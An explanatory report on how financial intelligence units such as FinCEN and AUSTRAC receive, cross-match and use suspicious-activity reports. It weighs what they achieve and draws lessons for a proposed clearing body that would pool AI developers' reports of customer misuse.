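# A Central Body for AI Misuse Reports, Modelled on Financial Intelligence Units

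## How a financial intelligence unit works

A financial intelligence unit (FIU) is a national body that receives reports of suspicious financial activity from banks and other firms, analyses them and passes the results to the police, the tax office and other authorities. The US unit is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department, and Australia's is the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre (AUSTRAC). Most other countries also have one. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that the Egmont Group, the network through which FIUs trade information across borders, has 182 members. A similar body could in principle collect reports from AI companies about customers who misuse their models.

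FIUs deal with the problem that a launderer can use more than one bank. Suppose a drug dealer has $45,000 in cash and pays $9,000 into an account at each of five American banks. A bank must file a routine report when a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in one day, but it can add up only the transactions it handled. Each bank sees one $9,000 deposit, which many honest people make, for instance after selling a car. Someone would need the records from all five banks to see that the deposits total $45,000.

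A central database is a partial solution because it contains only what the banks send. If all five banks think the deposit is ordinary, none of them reports it and the unit has nothing to compare. Pooling helps when at least some of the banks have noticed something odd, or when the law makes them report certain transactions even if they look ordinary. The United States and Australia rely on these two kinds of report in different proportions.

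### Receipt, analysis and dissemination

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standard for FIUs. It is an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing and evaluates how well countries apply them. The standard, *Recommendation 29*, is available from the FATF's Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, and gives an FIU three functions.

Receipt means that the firms legally required to report, known as reporting entities, send their reports to one national centre. These include, at a minimum, reports of suspicious activity. A country may add others, such as reports of wire transfers or large cash payments.

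Financial intelligence units do two kinds of analysis. Operational analysis focuses on particular people, assets and networks. An analyst follows a trail of payments to work out who has links to whom. Strategic analysis looks for trends across many reports. In August 2026, for example, FinCEN published a study of 67,540 reports from 2023 to 2025 about suspected human smuggling. Money services businesses, which wire money and cash cheques, had filed about 97 percent of them, and the number of reports fell by 62 percent in 2025. No single firm could have worked out either figure. The drop is hard to interpret, because smuggling may have fallen or firms may have reported less of it.

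Dissemination means passing the results on. An FIU can do this on its own initiative when it has grounds to suspect a crime, or when another authority requests it. The FATF wants an FIU to be selective in what it sends without being asked, so that the police can concentrate on the cases that matter. The FIU decides for itself whether to act on a request.

Under the standard, the unit should also be able to ask a reporting entity for more information and have access to police and administrative records, so that it can carry out these functions. It should be free from undue influence by politicians, government and industry.

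Countries house their FIUs in different places, and the FATF has no preferred model. Egmont Group's *Financial Intelligence Units* describes four:

- An administrative unit is an independent office that takes in reports and forwards disclosures to the police or prosecutors. The Egmont Group calls it a "buffer" between the financial world and law enforcement.
- A law enforcement unit works alongside the existing police agencies.
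- A judicial unit belongs to the judicial branch, which can react to a disclosure by freezing accounts, seizing funds or detaining people.
- A hybrid unit combines elements of at least two of these.

Council of Europe's *Financial Intelligence Units* mentions that some units can also suspend transactions, supervise reporting entities and, if they are police-type units, investigate. An FIU can therefore also be a regulator, as AUSTRAC is. Where an FIU sits inside a larger authority, the FATF asks that its core functions stay distinct from the authority's other work. The type of unit matters to the reporting firms because a report to a police unit goes straight to the police, whereas an administrative unit can, at least on paper, hold back a weak report.

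### One suspicion in the United States

Suppose a part-time shop assistant has used the same bank for two years to receive her wages and pay her rent. Within a fortnight, she makes three cash deposits of $8,500 on separate days, and each time most of the money is transferred to a company with which she has no obvious connection. The bank's monitoring software flags the pattern, and an employee opens the file.

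An alert of this sort is only a prompt to look. Whether the bank must report depends on a Treasury regulation, which the government's online code of regulations carries as eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. The transactions must add up to at least $5,000, and the bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect at least one of the following:

- The money comes from crime, or the customer is moving it to disguise its source or its owner.
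- The customer has designed the transaction to get round the reporting rules.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for this customer, and the bank has looked at the facts and can find no reasonable explanation.

The shop assistant's deposits total $25,500, each is a little under the $10,000 threshold for cash reports, and nothing about her job explains them. The bank does not need to prove a crime or even name one. "Reason to suspect" also means that the bank cannot defend itself by saying none of its staff were suspicious if the facts they had should have made them so.

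The bank must file its report within 30 calendar days of first detecting the facts that may call for one. If it has not identified a suspect, it has up to 60 days. In urgent cases, such as a laundering scheme in progress, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

The bank files a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to the FIU about conduct it suspects is criminal. The form has structured fields for the customer's name, address and identification numbers, for dates and amounts, and for the type of activity. It also has a narrative, in which the bank explains what happened and why it seems wrong. Computers can match the fields easily, but an investigator needs the narrative to understand what a match means. The bank doesn't send the supporting documents with the report. It keeps them for five years and must hand them over if FinCEN, a law enforcement agency or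 a bank examiner asks.

All banks file their suspicion reports on the same form and send them to the same place. This goes back to a 1996 rule, which FinCEN presented as a key step towards a single form, filing point and database. Reports in different formats at different agencies would have been hard to compare.

The bank may not tell the shop assistant about the report. The bank and its staff may disclose the report, or any information that would reveal that it exists, only to the authorities and in a few other permitted cases. If a lawyer in a private lawsuit subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse and notify FinCEN. Officials who receive the report are under a similar ban outside their official duties. Banks may, however, share the underlying facts with each other to prepare a joint report, provided that nobody involved in the transaction learns of the report.

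In return the bank gets a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a firm from liability when it shares information as the law allows. The customer cannot successfully sue the bank, its directors or its employees for making the report or for not telling her about it. The protection also covers reports the bank had no duty to make, so a bank that is unsure whether a case meets the test is safer reporting it.

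Some months later, an Internal Revenue Service agent is investigating the company that received the money. The agent enters its name in BSA Search, FinCEN's web tool for querying the reports (named after the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that requires them). The report on the shop assistant comes up if it names the company. If other banks have reported other people for moving cash to the same company, those reports come up too. The tool also accepts lists of names, identification numbers and addresses.

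In the United States, much of the use of the pooled data consists of this sort of query. According to FinCEN, 464 federal, state and local agencies have access to BSA Search and ran 2.52 million searches in fiscal year 2025. Certain federal agencies with the data built into their own systems ran another 61.38 million. FinCEN itself produced about 540 analytical reports that year, roughly one for every 8,900 suspicious activity reports it received. The ratio is crude, because one analytical report can draw on thousands of filings. Still, FinCEN largely maintains a database for others to search, often starting with a name they already have. This also leaves little of the Egmont Group's "buffer", because investigators can read the reports without waiting for FinCEN to select them.

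### How Australia does it differently

AUSTRAC's term for the same document is a suspicious matter report. A business must file one when it suspects "on reasonable grounds" that it has information relevant to a crime, or that a customer is not who they claim to be. AUSTRAC's guidance, updated in September 2026, explains that this standard is objective and depends on whether a reasonable person with the same facts and similar training would form the suspicion. The duty applies even if the business turns the customer away, because criminals may "test the market" to find a provider with weak controls. The American rule also covers attempted transactions.

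Australia sets no minimum sum for a report. In one example from AUSTRAC's guidance, a customer of a money transfer firm sends five payments in three months to a person in a country with a high risk of child sexual exploitation. Each payment is between A$50 and A$250 and is described as "family support", and the customer tells the firm that the money is for relatives. An analyst checks his history and searches the internet, and finds earlier payments to someone in another high-risk country but no sign of a family connection to either place. The firm reports him. The five payments total at most A$1,250, and an American bank would have no duty to report a sum that small.

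In Australia, reports are due within 24 hours if the suspicion relates to terrorism financing and within three business days for almost everything else, compared with 30 days in the United States. The difference is somewhat smaller than it looks because the two countries count from different points. An American bank counts from when it first detects the facts. According to AUSTRAC's *Suspicious Matter Reporting* (2025), the Australian period starts only when the responsible person has completed the checks and formed a suspicion, so much of the investigating happens beforehand. AUSTRAC expects those checks to be prompt, and quicker for more serious crimes.

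An Australian report has fields for the people, accounts and transactions involved, for the date on which the suspicion arose and, where relevant, for online activity and cryptocurrency. The narrative goes under the heading of "grounds for suspicion". AUSTRAC gives some fairly blunt advice on how to write it. A report that opens by calling a customer's activity suspicious, with no reason and no crime, is no good. A better one opens with the fact that a named customer tried to send money with what staff thought was a false ID. Several of the instructions are about making reports comparable:

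- Give names in full, without titles or abbreviations.
- Put a cryptocurrency wallet address in its own field, not in the narrative.
- Leave an optional field blank if the answer is unknown, and do not type "N/A".
- Quote the reference numbers of earlier reports about the same customer.

A thousand customers whose phone number is "N/A" would all look like the same customer to a matching program.

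Australia has also loosened its secrecy rule to let businesses work together more freely against financial crime. Until March 2025, a business could not disclose that it had filed a report, or anything from which a person could reasonably infer that it had. Unlike the American ban, the Australian offence of tipping off now covers only disclosures that would, or could reasonably be expected to, prejudice an investigation (AUSTRAC, 2025). Telling the customer is still the most obvious way to commit the offence, and the maximum penalty, according to AUSTRAC, is about A$39,000 or two years in prison.

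The biggest difference in quantity is the routine reporting of international transfers. Under the rules in AUSTRAC (2025), a reporting entity must report every instruction to send money into or out of Australia within ten business days, whether or not it is suspicious. It must also report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more. FinCEN's annual list of report types includes the cash reports but nothing like the transfer reports. The transfer reports are very useful for the problem of the five banks, because a launderer who sends money abroad through five Australian banks leaves five records at AUSTRAC even if no bank noticed anything. New forms for the suspicion and cash reports came in on 1 July 2026, but AUSTRAC (2026) announced no change to the transfer reports at that stage.

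AUSTRAC is Australia's anti-money-laundering regulator as well as its FIU. FinCEN is partly a regulator too. It enforces the Bank Secrecy Act and imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, though it can delegate the examination of banks to other agencies. Because AUSTRAC both supervises the reporting entities and analyses their reports, it can act when they fail to report. A body without a regulator's powers could notice the missing reports but would have no direct way to make businesses file them. After a campaign in the wealth management sector, AUSTRAC found that 98 percent of the businesses had not filed a single suspicious matter report in 2025, and that just three businesses had sent nearly two-thirds of the sector's total. It wrote to the sector to complain. AUSTRAC also fines firms. Its *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) records A$75,120 in infringement notices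 to Cointree, a cryptocurrency business, for allegedly filing its reports late.

An amending act of December 2024 extended the reporting duty to lawyers, accountants, conveyancers, real estate agents, and dealers in precious metals and stones from 1 July 2026. Finance Magnates' *AUSTRAC Names AI and Crypto as New Laundering Layers* put the number of incoming firms at about 80,000, which would make the regulated population roughly five times its previous size. Lauer's *AML crackdown begins* (2026) reported that by late August AUSTRAC was sending notices to estate agencies that had failed to register. However, AUSTRAC's February briefing, *Cost to small business* (2026), describes an offer to ministers to cut the number of suspicious matter reports that add little to its intelligence.

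The annual volumes below come from FinCEN and AUSTRAC. They predate the Australian expansion.

| | FinCEN, year to September 2025 | AUSTRAC, year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of suspicion | 4.8 million | 452,951 |
| Large cash transactions | 21.5 million | 2,038,848 |
| International transfers | No such report | 232,154,349 |
| Firms and others that report | About 335,000 | 19,374 |

The two countries produce reports of suspicion at a similar rate, about one a year for every 70 Americans and one for every 60 Australians. Both totals are rising. The American total was 4.3 million in fiscal 2022, and the Australian total grew by 19 percent in a single year. AUSTRAC receives more than 500 transfer reports for each report of suspicion, even after transfer reports fell by 41 percent from the year before. It expects the numbers of suspicion and cash reports to rise again as the new businesses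 start filing. Forty-two Australian agencies can search all these reports directly, and AUSTRAC's analysts made 507 intelligence products from them. That is not far short of FinCEN's total, despite a tenth as many reports of suspicion, but the two agencies may well not count products in the same way.

### The proposal for AI

The AI proposal borrows this arrangement. A developer that catches a customer misusing its models would send a misuse report to a central organisation, the clearing body, which would compare it with other developers' reports to find those that concern the same person, group or operation. This is called cross-matching. Suppose a gang of fraudsters uses one company's model to write messages to victims and another company's model to build a fake bank website. Each company might find enough to ban an account without knowing how large the operation is. An analyst with both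 reports could notice that the two accounts share a phone number. The proposal makes two claims: that developers' misuse reports are more useful together than apart, so somebody should pool them, and that one central body should do the pooling. Evidence that pooling catches criminals supports only the first claim, because developers could also send reports directly to each other, much as American banks may share facts for a joint report.

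A developer, for this purpose, is a company that trains frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and gives other people access to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A company that builds a product on someone else's model does not count, although its customers can also misuse the model. A company that trains a model and publishes it for anyone to download counts as a developer only for the access it provides itself, because it cannot observe what people do with copies on their own machines.

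A misuse report is a developer's record of an account, or a group of accounts, that it believes used its models to cause or prepare harm. Like a suspicious activity report, it does not require proof. It is about customers, so a report of a model malfunction would not qualify. A log of prompts would not qualify either unless it came with the developer's judgement. A failed attempt can count as preparation. Someone who asks one model for help with an attack, is refused and moves on to a competitor's model is doing what AUSTRAC calls testing the market. The competitor would presumably want to be told about the first attempt.

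Under this definition, all misuse reports are reports of suspicion. The proposal has no equivalent of Australia's transfer reports, which are filed whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. If a group divides its work so that each developer sees only innocent-looking requests, no developer will file a report and the clearing body will have nothing to match. The body could help only if at least two developers have each noticed part of the operation, or if one has and the body can question the others, as an FIU can question banks.

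## How reports from different banks are joined

Even when reports from many banks are in one database, someone has to search or compare them to find a pattern. Suppose one bank reports a man for odd cash deposits, and six months later another bank reports a woman for wiring money abroad. Both customers gave the same phone number. FinCEN holds millions of reports, and nobody will connect these two until an investigator searches for that number or a program compares phone numbers across the whole collection.

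Investigators and banks can join reports from different banks in several ways. These differ mainly in who has to be suspicious first and in how much data about innocent customers has to be shared.

### Searching the database

The most common method is a search like the one the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agent ran on the company's name. The banks send nothing new, and they don't find out that anyone has searched. FinCEN counts 3.9 million searches in fiscal 2025 by IRS criminal investigators alone, and AUSTRAC (2026) counts 10 million by 5,331 users in 41 partner agencies.

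The investigator needs a starting point, though, and will not find a suspect whom no bank has reported.

### Asking every bank about a suspect

Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, an American anti-terrorism law of 2001, lets investigators ask banks to search their records for a named person. FinCEN (2025) describes it as a way to find the accounts and recent transactions of people under criminal investigation. The investigators must have credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering. They send the names to FinCEN, which posts them on a secure portal for banks to download and compare with their own records. Banks have two weeks to report a match, and FinCEN instructs them not to reply if they find none.

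Investigators learn little from a match beyond where to look, and they still need a subpoena or some other legal process to get the account records. The rule about not replying saves thousands of banks from reporting that they found nothing, but it also means investigators can't tell from a missing reply whether a bank found nothing or didn't search properly.

In fiscal 2025, 114 agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects. The requests went to 13,887 financial institutions, which sent back 64,259 positive responses, or about nine for each subject. Some of these may be duplicates or false matches, but the figure supports the idea that suspects spread their business across many firms. The searches are also broad. If every institution checked every name, only about one check in 1,500 produced a match.

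Investigators are using the method more. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported a total of 7,948 requests since late 2002, and ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026) reported 9,091 a year later. The increase of 1,143 in twelve months compares with an average of about 350 a year before. The method is still rare compared with the tens of millions of database searches. Of 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's annual awards, 14 had used it, but these were high-profile cases, so the share among ordinary cases is presumably lower.

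The main drawback is that thousands of firms with no connection to a suspect learn that he is under suspicion. This would be a much smaller problem for an AI clearing body, because only a handful of developers train frontier models. If it sent all of them the phone number from a misuse report, perhaps ten companies would see it.

### Banks asking each other

Section 314(b) of the same law allows banks to share information directly with each other, without going through FinCEN. A bank that registers for the programme can contact any other registered bank about activity it suspects is money laundering or terrorist financing. The other bank may choose not to answer. If both follow the rules, a safe harbour protects them from liability for what they share.

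FinCEN issued a new fact sheet on the programme on 12 June 2026, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026). The fact sheet confirms that the safe harbour covers information about fraud and that banks may share in real time. The law firm Willkie (2026) lists data that banks may exchange, including video footage, IP addresses (the network addresses of customers' devices) and signs of fraud such as several accounts with similar identifying details. AI developers might want to share similar information with each other about a banned customer. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* points out that the fact sheet clarifies existing law and does not change the secrecy of the reports themselves.

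This works well when one bank's records point to another bank. The shop assistant's bank, for instance, can see that she passes her cash to a company with an account at a second bank. It can ask the second bank about the company and perhaps learn that twenty other people are paying it in the same way. The drug dealer with five banks is much harder to catch, because nothing in one bank's records points to the other four, so none of the banks would know whom to ask.

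More than 7,200 institutions had registered by fiscal 2025, but only about 1,690 mentioned the programme in a suspicious activity report that year, in about 65,480 reports, or 1.4 percent of the total. Banks may use the programme more than this suggests, since a conversation that clears a customer will not normally lead to a report. Still, most reports seem to come from a bank looking only at its own data.

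### Bank staff inside the intelligence unit

Australia has gone further and brought bank staff into AUSTRAC's offices. The Fintel Alliance, which AUSTRAC set up in 2017, has 30 members, according to AUSTRAC's *2024–25 Fintel Alliance Annual Report Extract* (2025). They include the four largest banks, PayPal, Western Union, several police forces and the tax office. The banks second staff to the alliance, and those with security clearance can work on classified cases next to AUSTRAC's analysts.

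One Fintel Alliance project investigated syndicates that deposited dirty cash into other people's accounts through ATMs. AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance Annual Report Extract 2021–22* (2022) describes one person who used three bank cards to deposit more than A$3.2 million over four months, including A$250,000 at a single machine in 90 minutes. The accounts belonged to people whose visas had expired. Analysts from the banks and AUSTRAC worked out the pattern together and tried to predict where and when the next deposits would be made. AUSTRAC then shared its findings with the banks, which filed 568 suspicious matter reports as a result. The police arrested 13 people and disrupted four syndicates.

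In this project, information went in both directions, whereas under ordinary reporting a bank may never hear what became of the suspicions it reports. The banks learned what to look for and found hundreds of cases they had not yet reported. AUSTRAC gives no comparison, so it is impossible to say how many of the arrests would have happened anyway.

The alliance has also started to pool raw data. In a 2023 trial, banks gave AUSTRAC transaction records so that it could look for patterns across banks, as AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance Annual Report Extract 2023–24* (2024) explains. The trial became a permanent function called the Collaborative Analytics Hub. In its first project, the participating banks handed over records of cash deposits at counters and ATMs under a legal notice, which gave AUSTRAC the power to collect data on customers whom nobody suspected. Data scientists from the banks helped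 choose the fields so that AUSTRAC took only what it needed.

The hub can solve the problem of the five banks because the pooled data would include all five deposits, even if no bank had reported any of them. AUSTRAC says the hub has found criminal networks that were not visible before and that police are now acting against. It does not give the number of networks or false leads.

AUSTRAC already plans to replace the hub, which its tender notice, *Collaborative Analytics Hub*, describes as "limited in scale, automation, and architectural maturity". The successor would have consistent data standards and exchange information in near real time. iTnews' *Fintel Alliance starts planning its next-gen analytics hub* describes this as a move from one-off projects to continuous analysis.

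### Tracing money through encrypted data

Australia's routine transfer reports do not cover domestic payments. Lynch (2020) explains in *Australia unveils world-first "privacy preserving" fintel encryption project* that when an investigator follows money from one Australian bank to the next, AUSTRAC has to send each bank a separate legal demand. A launderer can add another bank to the chain in seconds. Before the hub, the Fintel Alliance had a more ambitious plan called the Alerting Project, which was an attempt to follow the money through all the banks at once without any of them handing over their customers' records.

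The method that came out of it is FinTracer. Brand, Ivey-Law and Churchill, in *FinTracer*, explain it with the example of fraud against Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS). A criminal receives NDIS money at one bank, moves it through accounts at others and then sends it overseas. The first bank sees the NDIS payment and the last one sees the overseas transfer, but neither sees both. FinTracer works as follows:

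1. AUSTRAC creates two keys. All the banks get the public key, which can only encrypt, while AUSTRAC alone keeps the private key, which decrypts. AUSTRAC also sends out its query. This describes the accounts to start from (those that received NDIS money), the accounts to end at (those that sent large sums abroad), the kind of transfer to follow and the maximum number of steps.
2. Each bank finds the starting accounts among its own customers and attaches an encrypted 1 to each. Every other account counts as 0.
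3. For every transfer that fits the query, the payer's bank sends the payer's encrypted number to the payee's bank, which adds it to the payee's number. The encryption scheme allows a bank to add numbers that it cannot read. The payer's bank first mixes in an encrypted zero, so that the same number never looks the same twice. The banks repeat this for as many rounds as the query has steps, and keep a running total for each account.
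4. Each bank takes the totals for its end accounts and multiplies each by a random number. A zero stays zero, and anything else becomes a meaningless non-zero value. The bank adds some fake zeros, shuffles the list and sends it to AUSTRAC without any account details.
5. AUSTRAC decrypts the list and tells the bank which positions are not zero. The bank looks up those accounts and gives their details to AUSTRAC.

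Suppose an account at Bank A receives NDIS money and pays an account at Bank B, which pays an account at Bank C, which sends the money abroad. At the start, only the account at Bank A has a 1. The 1 reaches Bank B after the first round and Bank C after the second. The account at Bank C is an end account with a total above zero, so AUSTRAC gets its details. If a thousand other customers of Bank C sent money abroad but had no link to the NDIS, AUSTRAC learns roughly how many there are but not who they are.

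The method does not stop AUSTRAC from working with one bank to learn about customers at another, and it cannot detect a bank that gives false answers. Brand and colleagues think these risks are tolerable because AUSTRAC is a government agency and regulates the banks. An industry body owned by competing AI companies and without regulatory powers could not rely on that argument.

A match also doesn't prove fraud. A disabled person might pay a carer, who sends part of her wages to her parents in Manila. Depending on the sums in the query, the carer could show up as an end account two steps from an NDIS payment. Investigators would have to distinguish her from the fraudsters, and the more people like her there are, the more work this would take.

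Brand and colleagues tested FinTracer on real Australian transactions to check that it could find actual crimes, but they publish no detection rate or count of false matches. They do report its speed, which they measured on random synthetic networks of up to 134 million accounts and 268 million transfers, about the size of Australia's banking system in one month. Each round took about ten minutes on rented cloud computers, with one machine standing in for each of the four big banks. The calculation is practical on a national scale, but its value to an investigator is much less certain.

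FinTracer probably never entered regular use. The Alerting Project began in July 2019, and AUSTRAC (2021) still expected to take up to 18 months to build the platform and another 18 to 24 to install it at the banks. In 2022 the project "pivoted" to a proof of concept, which would complete the project by showing how the banks could apply the algorithm to real data. AUSTRAC wanted to do this using little of the banks' resources. AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance 2022–23 Annual Report Extract* (2023), which covers the next year's work, does not mention the project, and neither does the one for 2024–25. The algorithm has been public since 2023. By then AUSTRAC was testing the hub, which collects the banks' data in one place, a step FinTracer was meant to make unnecessary.

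The Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, has tested joint detection in two experiments. Project Aurora compared banks that monitor payments on their own with banks that pool their analysis, within a country and across borders. Project Hertha looked at whether the operator of a payment system, which sees transfers between many banks, could help them spot criminal accounts. Both found that the wider view helped, but both used synthetic data, in which the designers decide how the criminals behave. The results are therefore a reason to try the methods on real payments, but they don't show how many launderers a bank would catch.

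Copying FinTracer for AI faces a more basic obstacle. FinTracer relies on both banks recording the same accounts, date and amount for a transfer. A fraudster who writes his messages with one company's model and builds his fake website with another's leaves no such shared record. He may just copy the text from one browser window to another. The developers would instead have to match the customer himself, or traces of his operation.

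### Singapore and the Netherlands

Banks in both countries set out to share data through a common platform. Singapore's is now expanding, while the Dutch one has closed.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched COSMIC in April 2024 with six banks. Banks can use it to share information about customers who show signs of financial crime. So far sharing is voluntary and covers three risks in commercial banking. IBS Intelligence's *MAS unveils COSMIC to tackle money laundering and terrorism financing* lists these as the misuse of companies and other legal entities, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023* explains that a law written for the purpose sets out when and how banks may share, and what they must do to protect legitimate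 customers.

Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) reports that COSMIC will expand to cover more banks and more kinds of risk over the next two years. The regulator says COSMIC has helped banks identify suspicious networks, file more reports and close a significant number of questionable accounts. Account closures are weak evidence of success, however, because a bank may close an innocent customer's account when another bank raises a doubt. Adam Maniam, a Singapore lawyer quoted in Singapore Law Watch's *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*, expects COSMIC to be less useful when money crosses a border.

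Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) was more like Australia's analytics hub. Five Dutch banks created it to find unusual patterns in their combined payments that none of them could see alone, according to Finextra's *Dutch banks to create AML transaction monitoring utility*. Banks use COSMIC to share suspicions they already have, whereas TMNL looked for suspicious patterns that no bank had yet noticed, so it needed data about customers who had given no cause for concern. In principle it could have caught the man with five small deposits, whom COSMIC will miss unless at least one bank notices him.

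Collective monitoring was also much harder to justify in law. The banks signed the agreement to set up TMNL in July 2020, when the change to Dutch law that would allow such monitoring was expected but not yet made (Ropes & Gray, *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*, 2020). The European Union then wrote a new anti-money-laundering regulation that permits joint investigations only under strict conditions. Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire* reported that TMNL's way of working had no legal basis under the regulation. In July 2024 the banks decided that their model was incompatible with it and began to wind TMNL down (O'Donoghue, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*, 2024).

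The banks did not say that the monitoring had failed to find criminals. O'Donoghue (2024) reported in *Dutch FIU laments 'premature' wind down of TMNL* that the Dutch FIU considered the closure "premature". The new European rules also provide for information-sharing partnerships, and Projective Group, in its *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025), expects these to give banks more room to work together. A narrower successor may therefore be possible.

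The AI proposal is closer to COSMIC, because both rely on suspicions that firms already have. This should make the proposal easier to defend than TMNL was.

### Identifiers, formats and legal permission

All these methods need an identifier that points to a person or account and stays the same across firms. Banks have an advantage because they must check their customers' identities and each payment carries both sides' account numbers. Even so, matching people is harder than matching accounts. *FinTracer and Friends* (2023), by someone who helped assemble the FinTracer research team, describes a method for matching customer records between banks while they stay encrypted. The method would have had to compare lists of at least 20 million people each, and the author thought it was probably too complex and demanding for that. An AI developer may know a customer only by an email address and a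 payment card, both of which the customer can change quickly.

The firms also have to record the identifier in the same way. A computer will not match a phone number written with a country code to the same number written without one unless it is programmed to. Although Australia's big banks are among the best-resourced firms in the country, AUSTRAC still lists consistent data standards among the things its next platform should provide. Lynch notes that many banks struggle to get a single view of a customer across their own business lines, let alone across the industry.

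Finally, the firms need a legal gateway, a law that permits them to share the data and sets the terms. The two sections of the USA PATRIOT Act provide one for American banks, Singapore passed an act for COSMIC, and AUSTRAC's hub relied on legal notices. TMNL had engineers, data and the backing of five banks, but it started work before it had a secure legal gateway. A group of AI developers could easily make the same mistake, because software for comparing a few thousand misuse reports would take far less time to write than the law.

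## What financial reporting has achieved and what it costs

American investigators say they rely on the reports that banks send, but banks say the authorities ignore nearly all of them. Both sides have figures, and both sets are probably about right because they measure different things.

### How often investigators use the reports

The newest figures, in FinCEN's review of fiscal 2025, come from the agencies that use the reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, is more independent. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), which Congress ordered, uses access logs to determine how many of about 167 million reports of large cash transactions anyone had opened. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), which a member of a House banking subcommittee requested, includes a survey of 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal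 agencies, about 57 percent of whom replied.

Two older studies are less favourable. Europol, the EU's police agency, published *From Suspicion to Action* in 2017, using data up to 2014, and TaxLive summarises its main findings. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018 for *Getting to Effectiveness*.

| Source | What counts as use | Result |
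|---|---|---|
| FinCEN, fiscal 2025 | IRS criminal investigators searched the reports | 94% of their cases |
| FinCEN, fiscal 2025 | The main suspect appears in at least one report | 88.6% of new IRS cases |
| GAO, 2015–2018 | An investigator used reports in investigations | 72% of investigators |
| FinCEN, fiscal 2025 | The FBI links an active case to reports | 15.1% of terrorism cases, 47.6% of organised drug cases |
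| FinCEN, fiscal 2025 | A report prompted the IRS to open the case | 11.7% of new IRS cases |
| Europol, up to 2014 | The authorities investigated a report further | About 10% of reports |
| GAO, 2014–2023 | An agency opened a report in FinCEN's portal | 5.4% of cash reports |
| Bank Policy Institute, 2017 | The authorities contacted the bank about a report | Median of 4% of suspicious activity reports |

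The high percentages are shares of cases or investigators, and most of the low ones are shares of reports. Suppose the police have 100 cases and banks have filed 10,000 reports. If detectives find four useful reports for each case, the reports have helped with every case, but 96 percent of them have gone unused.

None of the definitions is quite right, either. A search of the database may find nothing, and a report that names a suspect may add nothing to the case. William Fox, a former FinCEN director, has said that when he asked the FBI what it did with the data, the FBI told him it was a good place to get a suspect's verified name and address. Anthony (2026) retells this in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* and compares the database to a phone book.

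The low figures leave out real uses. An agent can act on a report without contacting the bank, and the bank will count that report as ignored. The 4 percent also comes only from banks that track such contacts. Europol's figure depends heavily on Britain and the Netherlands, which received over 65 percent of the EU's reports in 2014, and Dutch firms report transactions that are merely "unusual". The 5.4 percent is for routine cash reports, and a similar count for suspicious activity reports would be much more relevant to AI misuse reports.

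The 11.7 percent is the best guide to how often reports reveal something investigators didn't already know. It has fallen slightly from the 13 percent that GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) gives for fiscal 2020 and 2021. Anthony, who works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates from it that 28.7 million reports of all kinds led to only about 275 investigations in 2025. But the 275 covers only cases that began with a suspicious activity report, which make up 89.3 percent of the IRS cases that began with any report, so the total on his assumptions is about 308. More importantly, he divides one agency's cases by the reports available to all agencies. FinCEN doesn't publish how many FBI cases began with a report, so outsiders can't calculate the rate for all agencies.

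FinCEN also surveys users of its search tool, and 90 percent of about 1,400 respondents said the data had helped them find new leads. The tool had more than 12,000 users a year earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), so perhaps one in nine responded. Those who did may well be the most enthusiastic users, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful.

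### Why better figures are hard to get

In a 2021 defence act, Congress told the Department of Justice to count every year how often reports contributed to arrests and convictions. The department's first attempt contained none of the required statistics, because none of the agencies it asked had supplied them. GAO looked into the reasons:

- No law defines "use".
- Investigators may read more than 100 reports for one case and find only some of them helpful, and their case systems don't record which ones.
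- Reports are secret, so prosecutors rarely cite them in court and leave no trail for anyone to count later.

The delay between filing and use also makes it hard to measure how many reports are used. A report that a bank files in 2023 and an agent first opens in 2027 counts as unused in any study done before 2027. Even the two agencies that keep some statistics, the IRS and the Secret Service, do not record this delay.

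Banks therefore get very little feedback on which of their reports were useful, so they can't easily learn to write better ones. FinCEN told GAO that it lacked the resources to give every firm individual feedback. It does write to firms whose reports contributed to cases nominated for its annual awards, but in fiscal 2025 there were 1,414 such firms, about 0.4 percent of those that file.

The most important number is how much crime would have gone undetected or undeterred without the reports, but nobody can observe it. Researchers have tried to estimate it indirectly. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, compared the number of reports in EU countries from 2006 to 2014 with convictions over the following five years. Hansen is affiliated with the Danish FIU, so the study was not the work of hostile outsiders.

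Jensen and colleagues found no relationship between reports and convictions when they compared each country with itself over time and allowed for the rise in both across Europe. In their simplest comparisons, which treat each country and year as a separate observation, a doubling of reports goes with only roughly 20 to 40 percent more convictions. But countries that file many reports may differ in other ways, such as having better police.

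This is evidence against measuring success by the number of reports, but it isn't good evidence that the reports are useless. The data had no convictions for five of the 28 countries and gaps for others, so a modest effect could be hard to detect. The study also counted only convictions for money laundering, so it would miss cases where a report helped convict someone of another crime, such as drug dealing.

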